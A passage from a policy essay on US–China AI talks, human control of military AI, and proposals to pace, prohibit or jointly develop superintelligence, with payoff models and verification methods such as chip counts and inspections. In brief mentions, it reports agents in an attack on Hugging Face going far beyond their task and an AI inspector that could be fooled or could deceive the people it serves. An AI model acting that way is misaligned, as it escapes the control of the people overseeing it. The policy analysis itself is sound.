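| AI dialogue | Agreed, with an exchange due by November | Agreed, with a round due in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expected it | Xi wants more coordination on security risks; Xinhua does not mention testing |
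| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed | Xi wants AI under human control; Xinhua does not mention military decisions |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says he and Xi agreed to some | Xinhua does not mention them |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The last row is minor, but it shows how an American announcement can go further than Beijing's. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen two months later, Xi talks about artificial intelligence and only Trump talks about super intelligence.

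### What "human involvement" would require

Bessent described the military understanding in at least three ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

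Rules on human control of weapons could differ greatly in what they allow. If a general sent 500 drones into an area and let them choose their own targets, this would satisfy a rule that a human must launch the operation, but break a rule that a human must decide whom to attack. If a rule covered only major actions, each country could decide that its own drone attacks were minor.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

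Even a clear rule could leave people with little real control. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, and may start accepting whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless the limits are clear. He also said China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. The Pentagon wants something similar from its own AI agents.

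The nuclear statement has a related gap, because it requires a human to make the decision but does not cover AI systems that might warn that human of an attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar had not detected any missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more than five. Human control helped because he had separate evidence and was willing to doubt the machine. An officer whose satellites, radar and analysis all fed into one AI system would find it harder to recognize a false alarm.

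Neither country could easily check whether the other was following rules on human control of weapons. Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. A government could also remove the need for human approval with a software update once a war had begun.

Still, both governments may largely follow the nuclear rule without being forced to. Neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his permission, and removing people from the decision would save only minutes. The incentive to keep humans in control is much weaker for drones and cyberattacks, where a machine that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. A written rule could help even there by giving officers grounds to object and each government something specific to ask the other about.

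### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting this year. Trade may take up much of their time, because they have to settle planned tariff cuts and decide what happens to the tariff truce.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Bessent sees no conflict between the military understanding and the race, and says the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, the United States can warn China about accidents without slowing the AI development that might cause them.

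The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful, saying in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the attention to working-level and military contacts suggests an effort to make the stability last. The fate of the Geneva talks is a reason for caution. In Miami, the two leaders could define what counts as an incident, name the offices that will answer the line and order regular tests of it. Neither country would have to reveal a model or accept an inspector to do this.

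## Agreements to limit or share superintelligence, and how they could be checked

An agreement to limit superintelligence would restrict what the United States and China build in order to prevent an AI accident, whereas a warning channel helps their governments talk after one. The United States would have to give up some or all of its lead, and each country would have to let the other check that it was complying.

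### When holding back pays

Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to winning the race with its superintelligence under control, 0.6 to both countries holding back, and −1 to losing control. If it races while its rival holds back, it loses control with probability p and otherwise wins, so the expected value of racing is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. When p is at least 0.2, this is no more than the 0.6 from holding back. If both governments have these values and believe the risk is at least 20%, neither expects to gain by breaking a joint promise to hold back.

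The threshold depends on these numbers, which are only illustrative. If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, the expected value of racing is 1 − 11p and the threshold drops from 20% to below 4%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is based on roughly this view and describes even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. It also cites estimates from Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, who put it at 20% in 2023. Experts who agree that the danger is serious could therefore fall on either side of the 20% threshold.

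Fear of losing control of superintelligence is not enough to stop a country from racing if its rival might be racing in secret. Suppose that when both countries race, each has an even chance of coming first, and the one that comes second gets a payoff of 0. A loss of control lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, whichever country caused it.

| Believed risk of losing control | Payoff from racing while the rival holds back | Payoff if both race | Holding back pays if the chance of a secret rival project is below |
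|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.35 | Never pays |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.25 | 71% |

In every row, both countries do worse if they both race than if they both hold back. But if one races, the other does better by racing too, so even two frightened governments can end up racing because neither trusts the other.

Inspections can help an agreement hold when governments see little danger, as well as when they don't trust each other. A government that puts the risk at 10% expects a payoff of 0.8 from racing in secret. If inspectors would catch its project in time in a quarter of cases, and it would get nothing when caught, its expected payoff falls to 0.6 and it no longer gains by cheating. Even a government that saw no danger would have no reason to cheat if inspectors caught 40% of secret projects.

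### A slower pace

The mildest proposal is to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that safety work needs time to catch up with what models can do. AI increasingly helps build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can go far beyond their assigned task. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could hijack large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

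Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which Amodei admits would be much harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

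Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States, and the American lead is too short to allow both. For example, if American companies are two years from a critical level at today's pace and China is seven months behind them, China would reach that level in 31 months at its present pace, so the Americans could delay by seven months at most. If tighter chip controls cut Chinese progress to 80% of its present pace, the limit would rise to almost 15 months. An American delay might also slow China, because its developers would have fewer new American models to distil.

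Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, but these controls make Beijing less likely to cooperate. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States also denies China computing power. One possible answer is to give China more chips if it lets inspectors monitor how it uses them. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

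Altman endorsed Amodei's plan in September. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the idea of pacing but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about an AI that escapes control inside the laboratory. It would also leave Beijing uncertain about a growing stock of secret American models.

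The blogger thezvi raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He points out that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence while it tries to set a good example, and he considers even its best practices far from adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that how large the risk is depends on how carefully people build AI. If he is right, a year of better testing could greatly reduce the risk. But slowing the race would mostly postpone the problem if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

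### A prohibition

Scher and colleagues propose stopping the race instead of slowing it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs, monitored medium ones and left small ones alone. The limits would apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

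| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to five years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than five years |

The ban's upper limit on training compute would be well below what existing models used. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used about four times the limit, Kimi K2.5 almost six times and GPT-5 about 66 times. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

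A limit on computing power alone would soon stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-5 within four years without exceeding the upper limit. By then, sixteen unmonitored chips could do in about three weeks what would take them five years today. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computing power needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

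The proposal would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits useful. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. The coalition would monitor these people's work through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

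This would give governments new powers to watch scientists, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison depends on superintelligence arriving soon. If it is decades away, scientists would be watched for decades before the surveillance prevented anything.

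The halt might last decades. The coalition would end it only when conditions were safe, perhaps after researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control. That could mean forgoing enormous benefits. Amodei, for example, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough, because AI could do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt it, since an early AI may be too weak to solve the problem, and one strong enough may already be dangerous.

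The coalition would also need nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. They expect that the two powers could persuade or pressure the others to join.

The plan would leave existing chips in place, so a country could quit and start training quickly. A million H100s running at 40% of their top speed could repeat GPT-5's training in about two days, or complete a training run 100 times as large in a little over six months. Other countries would have only those months to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories could give them a decade or more of warning, but it would also end most of the safe uses that the plan is meant to preserve.

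The proposal controls training more tightly than use, on the assumption that no existing model can do much AI research by itself. If one can, its owner could use it to find better algorithms without starting a banned training run. This problem has grown since the proposal was written. AI companies have already automated much of their programming, so an agreement reached in a year or two would probably also have to restrict how people use the strongest models.

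### Developing superintelligence together

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a voluntary halt would last. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and without verification each country would assume that the other was continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that countries use the threat of sabotage to gain time and that several of them later supervise development together. AI systems would improve their successors slowly, the supervisors would accept very little risk, and the countries would negotiate how to share the benefits.

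Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest tolerable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar limit on the risk of losing control of AI, while a government in a race might accept a risk of 10% or more. But nobody can yet measure that risk nearly precisely enough for supervisors to know whether they had met the standard.

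Sharing the benefits would make cooperation more attractive. If a safe joint project raised the value of cooperation from 0.6 to 0.9 in the earlier example, the lowest risk at which governments would have no reason to race would fall from 20% to 5%. Governments also would not have to give up the benefits of superintelligence for decades.

A joint project would, however, create the system that each country fears the other might seize. If the computers were in Nevada, the US president could expel the Chinese staff just before the project succeeded. The partners could encrypt the model so that it ran only with keys from both countries, or put the computers in a third country, but a government might still find a way to copy the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the joint project in one sentence of their conclusion and do not say who would host it or how the partners would divide the benefits.

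A prohibition could come first. Scher and colleagues give a cautious AI project under global monitoring as one possible condition for ending their proposed halt, so the two proposals may differ mainly in how long countries wait and how much safety research they do beforehand.

### An American offer backed by threats

Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, wants Trump to offer China a deal under which neither country would build superintelligence but both would keep competing over medicines and drones. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), he argues that the United States should try to win the race to use ordinary AI, but that nobody should win a race to superintelligence. If China refused the deal, the United States could threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the rule against building superintelligence.

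Such a threat might influence a government that does not believe superintelligence is dangerous, because it reduces the benefit of racing, just as inspections do. Hendrycks and Khoja also see threats as the natural route to an agreement. They argue that governments will not hurry to open their data centres without a strong reason, and that wary rivals will reject a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations.

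Hausenloy claims that the United States, acting alone, could stop anyone from building superintelligence. This is doubtful because a developer can restart from a saved copy and China can retaliate. The deal he offers China is also one-sided, because he does not explain who would punish the United States for breaking it. China would have little reason to accept a rule that only the United States could enforce. It might take the offer more seriously if both countries accepted the same inspections and penalties.

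Scher and colleagues also allow for force, but only after diplomacy and sanctions have failed and under rules the coalition has agreed in advance. These conditions should make an attack less likely to look like an American attempt to hold China back, but if China broke the agreement, enforcing it this way would still mean attacking a nuclear power.

### Counting the chips

To verify a limit, each country would first declare how many advanced chips it has, where they are and who owns them. Inspectors could compare these lists with factory and sales records, and use the location checks described earlier to look for chips that had moved. This should work fairly well for new chips, because only a few companies make them.

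Existing chips are harder to count because owners have resold some and smugglers have hidden others. If a country had three million H100s and left 1% off its list, the missing 30,000 could train a model the size of GPT-5 in about two months. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total, so Scher and colleagues reject the argument that old chips will stop mattering as factories make many more new ones.

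They also doubt that governments would trust voluntary declarations, because Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips. Both countries would use their spies, and the coalition would look for missing chips through shipping records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

### Looking for hidden sites

Data centres need a lot of electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat. The 30,000 missing chips would need about 40 megawatts. If they were all in one place, satellites might spot the power lines and cooling equipment, and the local grid's records might show the extra demand. A government could try to bury the site, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, so other countries would have years to notice the construction.

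A government could hide the chips more easily in places that already use a lot of power. An aluminium smelter can draw hundreds of megawatts, so 40 more might not stand out. The government could also divide the chips among 40 ordinary buildings, at about a megawatt each. Training one large model would then be harder, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication.

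Small sites are very hard to detect. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep without monitoring would use about 21 kilowatts, less than three electric cars charging at home. If training methods improved enough for a group of chips that small to produce a dangerous model, satellites and power records would not help detect it. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring consumer computers may be impossible, and say that governments should not do it even if they could.

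Several imperfect methods can work well together. Suppose satellites, power records, chip counts and informants each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 76%. If each has only a 10% chance, the total is 34%, still above the 25% that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example. These totals are too high if one well-chosen site can hide a project from several methods at once. A 34% chance of detection would also do little to reassure a government that expects a rival to dominate it after cheating successfully once.

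### Inspecting what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the owner is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues think this would initially require continuing physical access to the data centres. Inspectors could use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that nobody had removed the chips between visits. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might report how they were being used, so that inspectors could visit less often.

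Inspectors could try to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers by measuring how much data passes between them. In the main stage of training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a chip that answers customers' questions can work with only a few others. But in the later stage of reinforcement learning, a developer uses much of its computing power to let the model try problems, which can look a lot like serving customers from outside. Reinforcement learning has become more important, so inspectors might have to see the code as well as the data traffic.

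Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the prohibition allows. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This check works only for declared projects, and a government with a secret laboratory would keep its best ideas there.

Secret research may be the hardest thing to find, because it needs few people and little equipment until somebody wants to train a large model. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, partly because they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. A ban on AI research would remove that clue, because scientists who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too.

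### Inspections that reveal too much

Even inspections that can detect violations can fail for political reasons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control needs enough openness to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it makes the country less safe. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of their cases, inspectors who could find hidden weapons could also learn things that would help the United States attack Saddam Hussein's government.

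The earlier example shows how narrow the range of acceptable inspections may be. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 10% expects a payoff of 0.6 from joint restraint and 0.35 if both countries race. It would refuse any inspection that it thought would harm its security by more than the difference, 0.25. Yet it would cheat unless inspectors caught at least a quarter of secret projects. If every inspection thorough enough to catch that many also exposed too many secrets, both countries would race even though both preferred restraint.

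AI inspections could easily reveal too much. A few lines of code can give away a valuable training method, and a complete list of data centres would show an enemy what to bomb. Counting chips reveals much less than reading code, so the United States and China could start with a limit that inspectors can check by counting chips and measuring their power use, and leave limits on algorithms until they trust each other more.

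Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors to avoid much of the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI would examine the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the owner was complying, so human inspectors would not learn the other country's methods.

Both countries would have to trust the AI inspector. If Americans built it, Chinese engineers would want to check that it could not leak secrets, but they might learn how to fool it in the process. The host could also show it false records or a harmless copy of the real system, so people would still have to confirm that the inspector was connected to the right machines. If it reported a violation without giving evidence, the accused government could deny it. In *AI 2027*, AI systems negotiate a treaty and use it to deceive the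 people it is supposed to protect. A simple inspector with one narrow task would be safer than a highly capable one, but it might miss clever cheating.

### What Washington says about limits

Trump opposes limits on development. He responded to the calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. The joint guardrails he promised soon afterwards did not include a limit on what either country could build.

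Bessent seems slightly more open to an agreement. In his November speech, he said that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", The Straits Times reports. But he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. He said afterwards that even the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not change the competition, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

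The administration seems to think that the risk of losing control is low and that winning is worth a great deal. Better inspections alone would not persuade it to negotiate, since they only assure a government that its rival is keeping to an agreement which that government already wants. The administration might change its mind after a frightening accident, or if it lost confidence that the United States would win.

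Some Americans with influence over AI are more worried. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a 22 November essay that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party's main AI bill would require audits and disclosure but would not ban superintelligence.

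### What Beijing and Chinese experts say

Beijing has neither accepted nor rejected a limit. When a journalist asked about Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it proposed restricting China's access to chips.

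The two governments' texts on their new dialogue, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention a limit either. Xi's call in Shenzhen to "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), commits China to very little because he gave no threshold and did not propose inspections. Taken literally, it would rule out building any AI that people could not control.

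Chinese experts disagree about AI, much as American ones do. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) lists several who had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity, including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work in June 2024, and the Party's Central Committee discussed the dangers of AI that July. But Brakel also cites a report in The Economist that the science minister, Yin Hejun, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, were resisting restraint.

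In 2024, Brakel thought the cautious side was winning "for now". He works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and his evidence is over two years old. More recently, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. That shows official concern about safety, but China could tighten its rules at home without accepting foreign inspectors.

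China also has reason to be wary of a limit, because if both countries stopped training larger models but kept the ones they had, it would be left with the weaker models. The United States would object because it would lose the chance to extend its lead. A bargain might let China use somewhat better American models, or buy more chips for monitored data centres, in return for inspections. Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade.

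Scher and colleagues expect countries to build up to a full agreement in stages, starting with measures that create confidence and make AI development more open. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could be one of these. Each country could then declare its largest data centres and let the other inspect a few of them. Most of these centres are already visible from space, so this would reveal little new information. It would also show both governments whether inspections could work before either had to stop building anything.
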